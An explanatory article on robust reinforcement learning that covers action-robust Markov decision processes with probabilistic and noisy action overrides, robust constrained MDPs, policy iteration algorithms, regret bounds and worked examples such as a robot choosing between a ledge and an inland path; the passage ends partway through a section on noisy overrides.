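# Action-robust Markov decision processes and actuator faults in constrained control

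## What are constrained, robust and action-robust decision problems?

Action-robust Markov decision processes model control problems in which the action a machine carries out can differ from the action its controller chose. For example, a walking robot's controller commands a certain torque from each joint motor at every step, but a weak knee motor might deliver 40 newton-metres when the command was 50. Engineers often train such controllers in simulation, where the motors deliver exactly the commanded torque. They may also set a limit, such as a maximum joint speed, and the trained controller may keep within it in simulation. On a real robot with a weak knee motor, the same controller produces different movements, which may exceed the limit.

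Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, explain that wear and tear, uncalibrated sensors and differences between simulator and machine all change the dynamics, which can reduce a controller's reward and make it violate its constraints. In two of their simulated tasks, a walker has to walk under a limit on joint velocity while the experimenters alter the length of its thigh or torso. These alterations change the body, whereas a weak motor changes the action, so protection against one may not protect against the other. The definitions below make it possible to say which changes a given kind of protection covers.

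### Decisions, values and budgets

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a tuple

(S, A, p, r, γ)

of states S (for the robot, joint angles and velocities), actions A (torque commands), transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), rewards r(s, a) and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state and action suffice to fix the probabilities of the next state. The discount factor also governs how hard the problem is. Most algorithms scale with 1/(1−γ), as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out, so a farsighted planner with γ = 0.99 faces a factor of 100 where γ = 0.9 gives 10.

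A policy is a rule

π(a | s)

that gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state. Every ordinary MDP has an optimal policy of this simple kind. The harder problems below often do not, which is one reason why they need different algorithms.

The value function

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

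is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average from state s onwards. The Q-function

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), summed over next states s′,

is the same total for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward from the start and J_c(π) for the expected total of a second quantity, the cost. A constrained MDP is then the problem

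max_π J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

which asks for the most reward among the policies whose expected cost stays within the budget d. The budget binds the average. A single run can exceed it without breaking the constraint.

Most methods for such problems fold the constraint into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

The multiplier is the penalty per unit of cost. An algorithm improves the policy under the current multiplier, raises the multiplier if the cost exceeds d, lowers it if the cost is below d, and repeats.

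Suppose a robot has two gaits. The fast one has a reward of 10 and a cost of 6, the slow one has a reward of 6 and a cost of 2, and the expected cost may not exceed a budget of 4. If we multiply the cost by a fixed number and subtract it from the reward, the fast gait scores higher when that number is below 1, the slow gait scores higher when it is above 1, and they tie at exactly 1. The best policy within the budget picks a gait by tossing a fair coin at the start, which gives an expected reward of 8 and an expected cost of 4. A robot that may not randomise has to use the slow gait, for a reward of 6.

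### Worst cases and games

So far the transition probabilities have been known. A robust MDP replaces the single model p with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of models and judges each policy by the worst of them:

max_π min_{p∈𝒫} J_r(π, p).

Someone has to supply 𝒫, and the guarantee reaches no further than its edge. One standard recipe takes the transition frequencies in a data set and admits every distribution within a certain distance of them. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, use the radius

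ψ = √( (2/n) ln( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ),

where n is the number of recorded transitions from the state-action pair in question and δ is, in effect, the permitted chance that the truth lies outside. With 10 states, 2 actions, 100 records of every pair and δ = 0.05, the radius comes to about 0.51, on a scale where two distributions with nothing in common lie 2 apart. That is a wide margin for a tiny problem, and a robot with continuous joint angles never visits the same state 100 times.

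Even with 𝒫 in hand, finding the best robust policy is computationally intractable in general. The usual remedy is rectangularity,

𝒫 = 𝒫₁ × 𝒫₂ × … × 𝒫_|S|, with one factor for each state,

which means that nature may choose the worst case separately in each state. Under this condition, as Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain, robust value iteration computes an optimal policy efficiently. In a stricter version nature chooses separately for each pair of state and action, and the recursion is then

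V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ min_{p∈𝒫(s,a)} Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

The drawback of a rectangular uncertainty set is that it is too pessimistic. A robot's mass is the same in every posture, but a rectangular set built from a range of masses allows the robot to be heavy when it lifts a leg and light a moment later when it needs grip.

The minimum in these formulas already suggests an opponent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the connection outright: a robust MDP is a game between an agent that picks actions and an adversary that picks transition distributions, and once the adversary's rule is fixed an ordinary MDP remains. In a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. With π for the agent's policy and ν for the adversary's, the game has a value v* if

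v*(s) = max_π min_ν V^{π,ν}(s) = min_ν max_π V^{π,ν}(s).

Moving second never hurts a player, so the left side is never larger than the right. Strong duality means the two sides are equal, so neither player gains from seeing the other's policy first. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) recall the classical result that discounted zero-sum games have a value under suitable conditions if the players can randomise.

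A three-state example from Grand-Clément shows how randomizing can help the agent. From the start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability x and to a bad state otherwise, while action 2 has these probabilities reversed. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. An adversary picks x between 0 and 1. If the agent always takes action 1, the adversary picks x = 0 and the agent earns nothing. If it always takes action 2, the adversary picks x = 1, with the same result. An agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin reaches the good state half of the time whatever x is, for an expected reward of ½ per cycle. If the adversary has to commit to x first, its best choice is x = ½, which also gives the agent ½. The order of play therefore doesn't matter when the agent can randomize, but an agent that can't randomize gets 0 if it commits first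 and ½ if the adversary does. If the adversary can set the probabilities separately for each action, as the stricter rectangularity allows, randomizing doesn't help and the guaranteed value is 0.

The Lagrange multiplier also acts as an opponent, minimising L while the policy maximises it. For the two gaits, both orders of play give 8 if the robot may choose between them at random; otherwise one order gives 6 and the other gives 8.

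### Budgets that hold in every model

The robust constrained MDP puts the two extensions together:

max_π min_{p∈𝒫} J_r(π, p) subject to max_{p∈𝒫} J_c(π, p) ≤ d.

The policy has to stay within the budget under every model in the set, and it should have the best worst-case reward among the policies that do. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs for Sim2Real Transfer Learning* (Russel, Benosman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an autonomous car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a large fine for a collision. Engineers who move such a car from simulator to road want the limit on fines to hold there too.

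In a robust constrained problem, the model that is worst for reward and the model that is worst for cost need not be the same, although a real machine has only one set of dynamics at a time. Mankowitz and colleagues keep two separate worst cases, but they also define a milder objective that takes the worst case for the cost alone and the ordinary expectation for the reward. They recommend it where disturbances hurt the constraint much more than the return. Russel and colleagues observe that the two trajectories could not diverge in reality, and suggest evaluating both total reward and total cost under whichever worst case has priority. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train against one model that is worst for the weighted sum of the objective cost and the constraint costs. For any given weights, that model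 may differ from the one under which the policy exceeds the budget by the most. Separate worst cases are the cautious choice. A policy that passes stays within the budget under every model in the set, but its worst reward and worst cost may never occur together on one machine.

Lagrange multiplier methods are also less dependable here. They usually rely on strong duality, the equality of the primal and dual optimal values. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) does not rely on this equality, according to its title. This difficulty belongs with the detailed treatment of cost limits.

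### Where a disturbance can enter

In a robust MDP, the adversary can alter the transition probabilities. The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classifies this as one of four places where a disturbance can enter. An adversary can also falsify what the controller observes, such as by making a robot's straight knee appear bent, push on the robot's body from outside, or alter the action on its way from controller to motor. All four look similar to the agent, because in each case it acts on what it takes to be the current state and ends up in a state it did not expect. They differ in what the designer has to specify and in how much the adversary can affect.

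Some external forces have effects that no command to a system's actuators can reproduce. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues train a controller for a pole on a cart. The controller can push the cart along a line, while an adversary pushes on the pole itself in two dimensions, which no command to the cart's motor can replicate. They use forces because errors in a model can be treated as extra forces. Higher ground friction, for example, acts like a force at the contact points against the direction of motion. They argue that listing every parameter that might differ between simulator and world is infeasible, and that a learned adversary finds the harmful disturbances without such a list. The designer still has to decide where the forces act and how strong they may be.

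Action-robust MDPs require the designer to specify less than robust MDPs do. In the probabilistic version (PR-MDP), an adversary replaces the agent's action with probability α at each step. In the noisy version (NR-MDP), the machine executes a blend of the two actions in which the adversary's share is β. In both versions, a single number between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength, and the adversary chooses from the actions the machine already has. Tessler and colleagues present this as an answer to two complaints about earlier work, that the uncertainty sets of robust MDPs had no clear source and that force-based methods needed control over a simulator and lacked theoretical guarantees. An action adversary still implies a set of transition models, but the designer doesn't have to specify it explicitly.

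Generating the set from one number is convenient, but as *Robust Reinforcement Learning* also notes, such a set cannot contain every bad case. At each step the adversary can only cause what some available action would have caused. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) grants that this limits the adversary's influence by construction, and judges the approach better suited to uncertain actions than to persistent disturbances of the dynamics. Tessler and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that a heavier robot behaves like a robot against which an adversary applies an opposing force. That is plausible where the motors can produce such a force, but much less so where they cannot, as with the pole on the cart.

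### How the models developed

Work on MDPs with imprecisely known transition probabilities goes back to the 1970s. The modern theory of robust MDPs dates from 2005, when Nilim and El Ghaoui, and also Iyengar, showed that dynamic programming solves rectangular problems with little more computation than an ordinary MDP needs. Most later results concerned small problems with finitely many states. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues added adversarial forces to the training of neural-network controllers, drawing on H∞ control, which designs controllers for the worst disturbance. They mentioned the option of giving the adversary the same actions as the controller, but called it naive. Two years later, Tessler and colleagues built their theory on that option. Robust constrained MDPs followed in 2020, from Russel and colleagues, who tested them on an inventory problem and left robots to future work, and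 from Mankowitz and colleagues, who tested them on simulated robots. Research on both action-robust and robust constrained problems continues. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a perturbation to each action and limits the size of every component by a single number, ε. For robust constrained problems with convex, rectangular uncertainty sets, Bossens and Nitanda prove that the error of a sample-based algorithm shrinks with the cube root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

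## What is the best policy when an adversary sometimes replaces the action?

In a probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the agent and an adversary each choose an action in every state, and a biased coin decides which of the two the machine carries out. Everything else is as in an ordinary MDP. With probability 1−α the machine carries out the agent's action, drawn from its policy π, and with the override probability α it carries out the adversary's action, drawn from a policy π̄. The machine therefore behaves as if it followed the mixed policy

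π_mix(a | s) = (1−α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s).

The value of the agent's policy is this mixed policy's value against the most harmful adversary, min_π̄ V^{π_mix}(s), and the best policy maximizes this value. The problem is an ordinary MDP at α = 0, while at α = 1 the agent never acts, so all its policies are equally good.

Because α is the chance of an override at each step, even a small value adds up over a long task. A robot that takes 20 steps has a 33% chance of at least one override if α is 0.02, and an 88% chance if α is 0.1. An override at one step doesn't change the chance of an override at the next.

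### Why the best policy does not need to randomise

For any pair of policies, the value of a state is an average over the two possible sources of the action:

V(s) = (1−α) Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a) + α Σ_b π̄(b | s) Q(s, b).

Here Q is the Q-function of the mixed policy, so overrides are possible again from the next step onwards. The agent's probabilities appear only in the sum over a, and the adversary's only in the sum over b. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the agent does best by always choosing the action with the highest Q. For the same reason the adversary does most harm by always choosing the action with the lowest Q. This gives the optimality equation

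V*(s) = (1−α) max_a Q*(s, a) + α min_b Q*(s, b),

where Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), summed over next states s′.

The equation has exactly one solution. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most x in every state, then the right-hand sides computed from them differ by at most γx. A computer can therefore start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly to get as close to V* as needed.

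The equation also shows why a deterministic policy is enough and why the order of play doesn't matter. In a general zero-sum game, the payoff depends on the combination of the two players' choices, so a predictable player can lose out, as in the earlier example where the agent had to flip a coin. In a PR-MDP, the machine carries out only one player's action at each step, so knowing the agent's next action doesn't help the adversary, whose own action counts only when the agent's does not. Tessler and colleagues prove for discounted problems that an optimal deterministic policy exists and that max-min equals min-max even when both players must play deterministically. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, prove the same for episodes of fixed length by working backwards from the last step. They write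 ρ for α and also give a medical example, in which a patient departs from the doctor's treatment plan by forgetting a dose or taking too much.

The term α min_b Q*(s, b) does not depend on the action the agent chooses in state s, so in a one-step task the best action would be the same for every α below 1. In longer tasks, the override probability affects the policy only by changing the values of the next states. A robust policy therefore avoids states in which some available action would be disastrous, even though the agent would never choose that action itself.

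### The ledge and the inland path

Suppose a robot at a fork can go along a ledge or take an inland path. On the ledge, the intended step pays 10 and the worst action, a step over the edge, pays −100. Inland, the intended step pays 8 and the worst action pays 0. The two paths are then worth

ledge: (1−α) · 10 + α · (−100) = 10 − 110α,

inland: (1−α) · 8 + α · 0 = 8 − 8α.

An ordinary planner takes the ledge because its value of 10 is higher than the inland path's 8. The inland path becomes better when 102α exceeds 2, that is, when α exceeds about 0.02. At α = 0.1, the ledge is worth −1 and the inland path is worth 7.2.

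The threshold depends on how bad the worst action is. It equals g / (g + h), where g is the extra reward on the ledge without an override and h is the extra loss there with one. If the penalty for a fall were 20 instead of 100, the robot should stay on the ledge for any α below about 0.09.

The best policy also depends on the assumption that overrides are hostile. If the replacement is instead picked at random between the intended and the worst action, the ledge is worth 10 − 55α and the inland path 8 − 4α, and the threshold roughly doubles to 0.039. A designer whose robot slips in this random way in 3% of steps, but who models the slips as an adversary with α = 0.03, will send the robot inland even though the ledge has the higher average return.

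The guarantee still holds if α is set too high. An adversary with an override probability of 0.1 could copy the agent's own action half of the time, which would have the same effect as an override probability of 0.05. The worst-case value at α = 0.1 is therefore a lower bound for every lower override probability and every milder kind of replacement. But an excessive α reduces the reward. At a true override probability of 0.01, the ledge is worth 8.9 even against an adversary, and a robot trained for 0.1 gives that up for 7.92. Tessler and colleagues mention that α could vary from state to state, which would suit a machine more likely to slip in some places than in others.

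### Computing the policy when the model is known

Probabilistic Robust Policy Iteration (PR-PI), which Tessler and colleagues introduce, starts with an arbitrary adversary and repeats two steps.

1. Hold the adversary's policy π̄ₖ fixed and compute the agent's best reply πₖ. With the adversary fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP with reward (1−α) r(s, a) + α r(s, π̄ₖ(s)) and correspondingly mixed transition probabilities, so any standard MDP solver will do.
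2. Compute the value vₖ of this pair of policies. In every state, let the new adversary choose the action b with the lowest r(s, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, b) vₖ(s′).

The procedure stops when the policies no longer change. The ledge example illustrates the procedure with α = 0.1, no discounting, and overrides allowed at the fork too, where the adversary can send the robot down the wrong path. The initial adversary is harmless because it heads for the ledge and then takes the intended step.

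| Round | Adversary on the two paths | Adversary at the fork | Agent's best reply at the fork | Value of the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intended step | ledge | ledge | 10 |
| 2 | worst action | inland | inland | 7.2 |
| 3 | worst action | ledge | inland | 6.38 |

After round 1, the adversary learns to step over the edge. At the fork it picks the inland path, which still looks worse for the agent. In round 2, the agent switches to the inland path. The adversary then steers towards the ledge when it gets control at the fork, which gives a value of 0.9 × 7.2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 6.38. After that, neither policy changes. The value falls from round to round and never drops below the true optimum. Tessler and colleagues prove this for the method in general.

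Step 2 would be harder in a general zero-sum game because the adversary would have to solve a small max-min problem in every state, since the harm from its action would depend on the agent's simultaneous choice. In a PR-MDP, the agent's part of the formula does not contain b, so taking a minimum is enough. The roles can also be swapped, so that the adversary computes a full best reply and the agent improves one step at a time.

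The soft version, Soft PR-PI, keeps step 1 but moves the adversary only part of the way:

π̄ₖ₊₁ = (1−η) π̄ₖ + η π̄′, with a step size η between 0 and 1.

This is a step of the Frank-Wolfe method, published in 1956, which minimises a function over a convex set, here the set of all adversary policies. An ordinary gradient step might leave that set, for example by making some probabilities negative. A Frank-Wolfe step instead finds the policy π̄′ in the set that has the smallest inner product with the gradient, then moves a fraction η towards it. The result stays in the set because a mixture of two policies is always a policy.

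The adversary π̄′ is the one that PR-PI computes in step 2. The gradient of the value with respect to the probability π̄(b | s) is the product of α, the discounted frequency of visits to s, and Q(s, b). Within a state, only Q(s, b) depends on the action, so the inner product is smallest when π̄′ puts all its probability on the action with the lowest Q. Soft PR-PI with η = 1 is therefore identical to PR-PI.

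For any η above 0, the largest error over all states shrinks in each round by at least the factor 1 − η + γη:

‖vₖ − V*‖ ≤ (1 − η + γη) ‖vₖ₋₁ − V*‖.

The factor that multiplies the error each round is a weighted average of 1, for the share 1−η of the adversary that stays the same, and γ, for the share η that moves to the new policy. With γ = 0.9 and η = 1, the factor is 0.9, and seven rounds are enough to halve the error. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.99, and halving takes 69 rounds. These are worst-case figures, and each round includes solving a complete MDP.

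Soft PR-PI is the slower method, but it may cope better with errors. Tessler and colleagues call this a reasonable assumption, by analogy with conservative policy iteration, a method for ordinary MDPs that also takes partial steps. They leave the proof to future work. One difficulty they point out is that a small change in the adversary can cause a large change in the agent in Soft PR-PI, whereas the policy changes gradually in conservative policy iteration.

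The ledge example shows the problem when α = 0.1 and η = 0.1. An adversary that starts out harmless becomes slightly more hostile with each update, stepping over the edge with probability 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. The agent's best reply is to stay on the ledge only while this probability is below about 0.196, so it stays after the first two updates and abandons the ledge completely after the third. Tessler and colleagues still base their neural-network training on the soft version, but they replace the exact solutions with gradient steps.

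### Learning when the model is unknown

Both algorithms require every reward and transition probability to be known. In 2019, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues removed that requirement with a robust form of temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts value estimates after each observed step. They proved that it converges to the optimal robust Q-function but did not bound how much data it needs. Liu and colleagues give such a bound for their algorithm, Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC).

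The problem has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. The algorithm trains in an environment without faults and produces the overrides itself. For every state, action and step, it stores an upper estimate of the optimal Q-value and a lower estimate of its current policy's Q-value. The upper estimates start at the highest possible total reward for the remaining steps, and the lower estimates start at 0. Each episode then goes as follows.

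1. In each state, the agent's candidate is the action with the highest upper estimate, and the adversary's candidate is the action with the lowest lower estimate. The algorithm carries out the agent's candidate with probability 1−α and the adversary's with probability α.
2. It records the reward and the next state, and updates its average rewards and its transition frequencies.
3. It goes backwards from the last step to the first and recomputes both estimates from this data. To the upper estimate it adds a margin for uncertainty, and from the lower estimate it subtracts the same margin. The margin shrinks as the number of visits grows.
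4. It computes upper and lower values for each state with the weights 1−α and α, as in the optimality equation. The lower and upper values of the initial state form the certificate for the new policy.

With high probability, the best achievable worst-case reward and the current policy's worst-case reward both lie between the lower and upper values. If the certificate runs from 6.0 to 7.5, the policy earns at least 6.0 on average against any adversary with this α, and no policy's worst-case average is more than 1.5 higher. The algorithm returns the policy with the narrowest certificate.

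The simulated overrides imitate the fault, and they also help the learner find out how harmful bad actions are. A learner has to know how bad a fall is to estimate the value of the ledge, but an ordinary learner has little reason to keep trying actions that cause falls. In ARRLC, the agent favors actions with high upper estimates, and the adversary favors actions with low lower estimates. An untried action still has the maximum upper estimate and a lower estimate of 0, so both have a reason to try it. The adversary's actions supply only a fraction α of the data, but errors about those actions also affect the value with weight α. This helps to explain why the number of episodes in the bound below does not grow as α becomes small.

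### How many episodes does it take?

The regret after K episodes is the sum, over the episodes, of the difference between the best worst-case value and that of the policy in use. For ARRLC, Liu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1−δ it is at most of the order

√(S A H³ K) · ι + S² A H³ ι², where ι = log(2SAHK/δ).

The regret per episode therefore falls roughly like 1/√K, so it takes four times as many episodes to halve it. The number of episodes that suffice for a policy within ε of the best is of the order

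S A H³ ι² / ε² + S² A H³ ι² / ε.

For small ε the part with ε² dominates. Doubling the length of an episode then multiplies the requirement by eight, apart from logarithms.

Liu and colleagues describe these bounds as minimax optimal, meaning that no other algorithm has a better guarantee for the hardest problem of the same size. Earlier authors had shown that for every algorithm there is an ordinary MDP on which its regret is at least of the order √(S A H³ K), and one on which it needs at least of the order S A H³ / ε² episodes. ARRLC matches both lower bounds up to logarithmic factors when K is large and ε is small. In the journal version, which has the same title, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) conclude that action-robust learning has the same barriers as standard learning and that robustness is possible "without additional complexity costs".

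The upper bound directly establishes the part of this claim that matters most in practice, that robustness to overrides needs no more data than ordinary learning. The argument that no algorithm can do better is weaker. Liu and colleagues observe that a PR-MDP with α = 0 is an ordinary MDP, so the known lower bounds apply to it. This rules out a better guarantee that covers all values of α at once, but it does not show that the problem is equally hard at α = 0.2. At α = 1 the problem is clearly easier, because all policies have the same value and the regret is zero from the start.

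Learning in a PR-MDP takes less data than in a general game because of its special structure. Two general algorithms for zero-sum games, Nash value iteration and V-learning, could solve the same problem, but their bounds are larger. The bound for Nash value iteration is larger by a factor of A, since the outcome in a general game depends on the pair of actions and the learner must learn about every pair. The bound for V-learning is larger by a factor of H². Liu and colleagues also give a model-free variant of their own algorithm, which stores value estimates but no transition frequencies. It updates only the state-action pairs it has just visited, and it keeps its old action in a state if the new one does not improve the lower value. It needs on the order of S A H⁵ / ε² samples for small ε, which is also a factor of H² more, or 10,000 times more for episodes of 100 steps.

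All of these bounds are too large to be practical training budgets, even for small problems. For a grid of 48 cells with four moves, episodes of 100 steps, and ε = 1 out of a maximum total reward of 100, S A H³ / ε² is 192 million episodes before constants and logarithms. Training would take about 111 days at five seconds per 100 episodes, which is roughly the speed Liu and colleagues report for ARRLC on a grid of this size.

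### What the experiments tested

Liu and colleagues tested ARRLC on that grid and on a simulated pendulum. The grid is Cliff Walking, a standard exercise with 4 rows and 12 columns. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, and a cliff fills the ten cells between them. Each move carries a penalty of 1. A move into the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and sends the player back to the start. The shortest route takes 13 moves and runs along the edge of the cliff. If an adversary pushes the player down in 20% of steps, the chance of passing all ten edge cells without a fall is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

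In the other task, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the reward is 1 for every step the pole stays within a certain angle. Training took about 22 seconds per 100 episodes on one processor core.

Episodes in both tasks had 100 steps. Liu and colleagues trained ARRLC with α = 0.2 and, for comparison, ORLC, a non-robust algorithm of similar design that also issues certificates. During testing, they replaced the action with probability p, using either a random action or a fixed harmful one (a step down on the grid, or a 0.5-newton push to the left on the cart). They averaged the reward over 100 runs for each setting. They plot the rewards for several values of p and describe ARRLC's as much higher overall. In a separate comparison, ARRLC reached good policies in fewer episodes than the robust TD algorithm.

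The tests support the claim that ARRLC protects against overrides, but they are easier than the worst case in the theory because a fixed push to the left is not the most harmful action in every state. When the pole is falling to the left, that push helps to catch it. An adversary trained against each finished policy would have been a stricter test. Both tasks are also small enough for a table of values, whereas a walking robot has far too many states for such a table.

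Later work on the data requirements of robust learning mostly treats different adversaries. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) covers robust MDPs in which nature may choose any transition distribution within a certain Kullback-Leibler divergence of a nominal one. This divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. The data requirement matches that of ordinary learning if the permitted divergence is small enough, which requires at least that it be below (1−γ)², or 0.0001 at γ = 0.99. The bound for ARRLC has no comparable restriction on α.

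Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, study a continuous system with unknown dynamics and a safety constraint, in which the agent's and the adversary's actions jointly affect the next state. Their algorithm's regret also grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with episode length.

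### The same problem as a robust MDP

A PR-MDP is a special case of a robust MDP. Let P^π̄ be the transition probabilities that result if the adversary always acts, and r^π̄ the corresponding expected reward. Tessler and colleagues show that the best policy in the PR-MDP is also the best policy in the robust MDP with the models

𝒫_α = { (1−α) P + α P^π̄ } and rewards ℛ_α = { (1−α) r + α r^π̄ },

where π̄ runs through all policies, including those that randomise.

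Tessler and colleagues write the transitions and rewards as two separate sets, but the equivalence is exact only if the transition and reward come from the same π̄. Suppose one action gives a low reward but leads to a good state, while another gives a high reward but leads to a bad state. An adversary that could combine the first action's reward with the second action's transition could do more harm than one that has to choose a real action.

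The uncertainty set is rectangular because the adversary chooses separately in each state. In general, the best policy for a robust MDP with such a set may have to randomise, as in the earlier coin example. Here a deterministic policy is enough, because the most harmful replacement in a state is the same whatever action the agent chose. Letting the adversary pick a different replacement for each of the agent's actions would therefore not make the worst case any worse.

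Which models the set contains depends on the available actions. Suppose a state has only two actions: "left", which always leads to L, and "right", which always leads to R. At α = 0.1, the set contains models in which "right" leads to R with probability between 0.9 and 1, and otherwise to L. An uncertainty set that allowed a tenth of the probability to move to any state would also include models in which "right" leads to a third state, X, one time in ten. In the PR-MDP, the probability of reaching X is 0 for every α because neither action leads there. A later section covers whether a change in mass or friction can lead to such a state.

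## What changes when the adversary adds a bounded perturbation to every action?

In a noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the adversary alters every action a little instead of replacing some actions completely. The agent chooses a, the adversary chooses ā, and the machine carries out the blend

u = (1−β) a + β ā,

where the mixing weight β is the adversary's share. Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 (full torque in one direction) to 1 (full torque in the other), and β is 0.1. The agent then contributes at most 0.9 in either direction and the adversary at most 0.1. If the agent commands 1 and the adversary plays −1, the motor delivers 0.8. If the agent commands 0, the motor delivers something between −0.1 and 0.1. In general, the delivered torque can differ from the command by up to β(1 + |a|), so the adversary can change a full command by twice as much as a zero command.

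An agent that knows β can compensate for its reduced share. To centre the torque on 0.5, it commands 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the motor then delivers between 0.4 and 0.6. It can't remove the adversary's contribution or centre the torque above 0.9.

The blend also has to be an action that the machine can carry out. Torques can be blended because a motor that can deliver two torques can deliver every torque between them. But if the only actions are "left" and "right", a blend of 90% left and 10% right doesn't correspond to any action. NR-MDPs therefore need continuous actions, whereas PR-MDPs also work with discrete ones.

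The optimality equation for the worst-case value is

V*(s) = max_p min_b E[ Q*(s, (1−β)a + βb) ], with a drawn from p,

where p is a probability distribution over the agent's actions and Q*(s, u) is, as before, the value of executing u in state s. Tessler and colleagues show that the equation has exactly one solution if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the action, and that this solution is the value of the game when both players may randomise. Both actions are inside the same Q, so the equation doesn't split into a separate maximum and minimum as it does in a PR-MDP.

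### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Consider a machine with a single state and a reward equal to the square of the executed action, u². Large torques pay well, and their direction doesn't matter. With β = 0.1 the reward is

(0.9a + 0.1b)² = 0.81a² + 0.18ab + 0.01b².

If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is 0.8² = 0.64. The reward is the same with the signs reversed, and weaker commands yield less, so 0.64 is the most a deterministic policy can guarantee.

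If the agent chooses between 1 and −1 by a fair coin, the term 0.18ab averages to zero and the expected reward is 0.81 + 0.01b². Any nonzero b raises this, so the adversary does best to play 0, and the agent is guaranteed an expected reward of 0.81. No other policy guarantees more, because against an adversary that always plays 0 the agent earns (0.9a)², which is at most 0.81.

Tessler and colleagues use this game as the counterexample that proves their Proposition 4. A deterministic policy guarantees (1−2β)² up to β = 0.5 and nothing beyond that, while the coin guarantees (1−β)². (Their printed proof has b instead of b² in the last term, but this doesn't affect the result.) Proposition 4 also covers the order of play when both players must be deterministic. At β = 0.1, the agent gets 0.81 instead of 0.64 if the adversary commits first, so max-min and min-max differ.

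Proposition 4 shows only that some NR-MDPs require randomisation. Suppose the reward is −(u − 0.5)², so the agent's target torque is 0.5. The agent chooses 0.5, the adversary shifts it by 0.1, and the loss is 0.01. Randomising would only add to the error. More generally, if Q is concave in the executed action, as it is here, the agent can replace any random choice with its average without doing worse. In this game the adversary has to randomise instead, because an agent that knew the direction of the push would cancel it.

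*Risk-Minimizing Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Differential Game via Path Integral Control* (2023) gives another case where deterministic policies are enough. It treats a continuous-time game in which the two players' inputs enter the dynamics as separate terms and each player optimises a quadratic expression. The game satisfies the Isaacs condition, meaning the order of minimum and maximum makes no difference at any instant.

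Randomisation is useful when a bad action lies between two good ones. A vehicle heading straight for a post can pass it on the left or the right, but an adversary that knows which side it will take can push it back towards the post. In a real vehicle the advantage of randomising would be brief, because once the vehicle has begun to turn left, its state has changed and left is the better side. In the one-state example the state never changes, so randomising remains useful at every step.

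The coin also helps only if the adversary must choose before it sees the draw. If it sees the draw first, it pushes against whichever action comes up, and the agent is back at 0.64. Tessler and colleagues rule this out by letting the adversary's policy depend only on the state. In robust MDP terms, nature chooses once per state rather than separately for each action. A weak motor that always delivers less than the command would act like an adversary that sees the draw, so the right model depends on the fault.

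### A small game in every state

PR-PI, in which the adversary switches to the action with the lowest Q in each round, can fail in an NR-MDP. Suppose the adversary in the squared-action game starts with −1. The agent's best reply is also −1, which gives a reward of 1 because both actions push the same way. The adversary then switches to 1, the agent follows, and the reward is 1 again. This cycle repeats forever, so the computed value never approaches 0.81.

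Smaller updates don't solve the problem. If the adversary moves only a tenth of the way in each round, as in Soft PR-PI with η = 0.1, its policy approaches an almost even mixture of 1 and −1, and the computed value stays around 0.83. But the agent's best reply in every round is still either 1 or −1, and each guarantees only 0.64.

In a PR-MDP with α = 0.1, the squared-action reward would average 0.9a² + 0.1b², so b = 0 would be the most harmful choice against every a. In the NR-MDP, the reward includes the term 0.18ab, so the most harmful b depends on a. The adversary therefore has to choose an action that still does well after the agent replies. Tessler and colleagues replace the simple minimum in the second step with a one-step min-max problem in every state. They point out that a single gradient calculation can't solve this problem either, since the gradient describes the harm to the agent's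 current policy, not to its best reply.

With only three actions per player, −1, 0 and 1, the one-step problem at β = 0.1 has the following rewards.

| Agent's action | Adversary plays −1 | Adversary plays 0 | Adversary plays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

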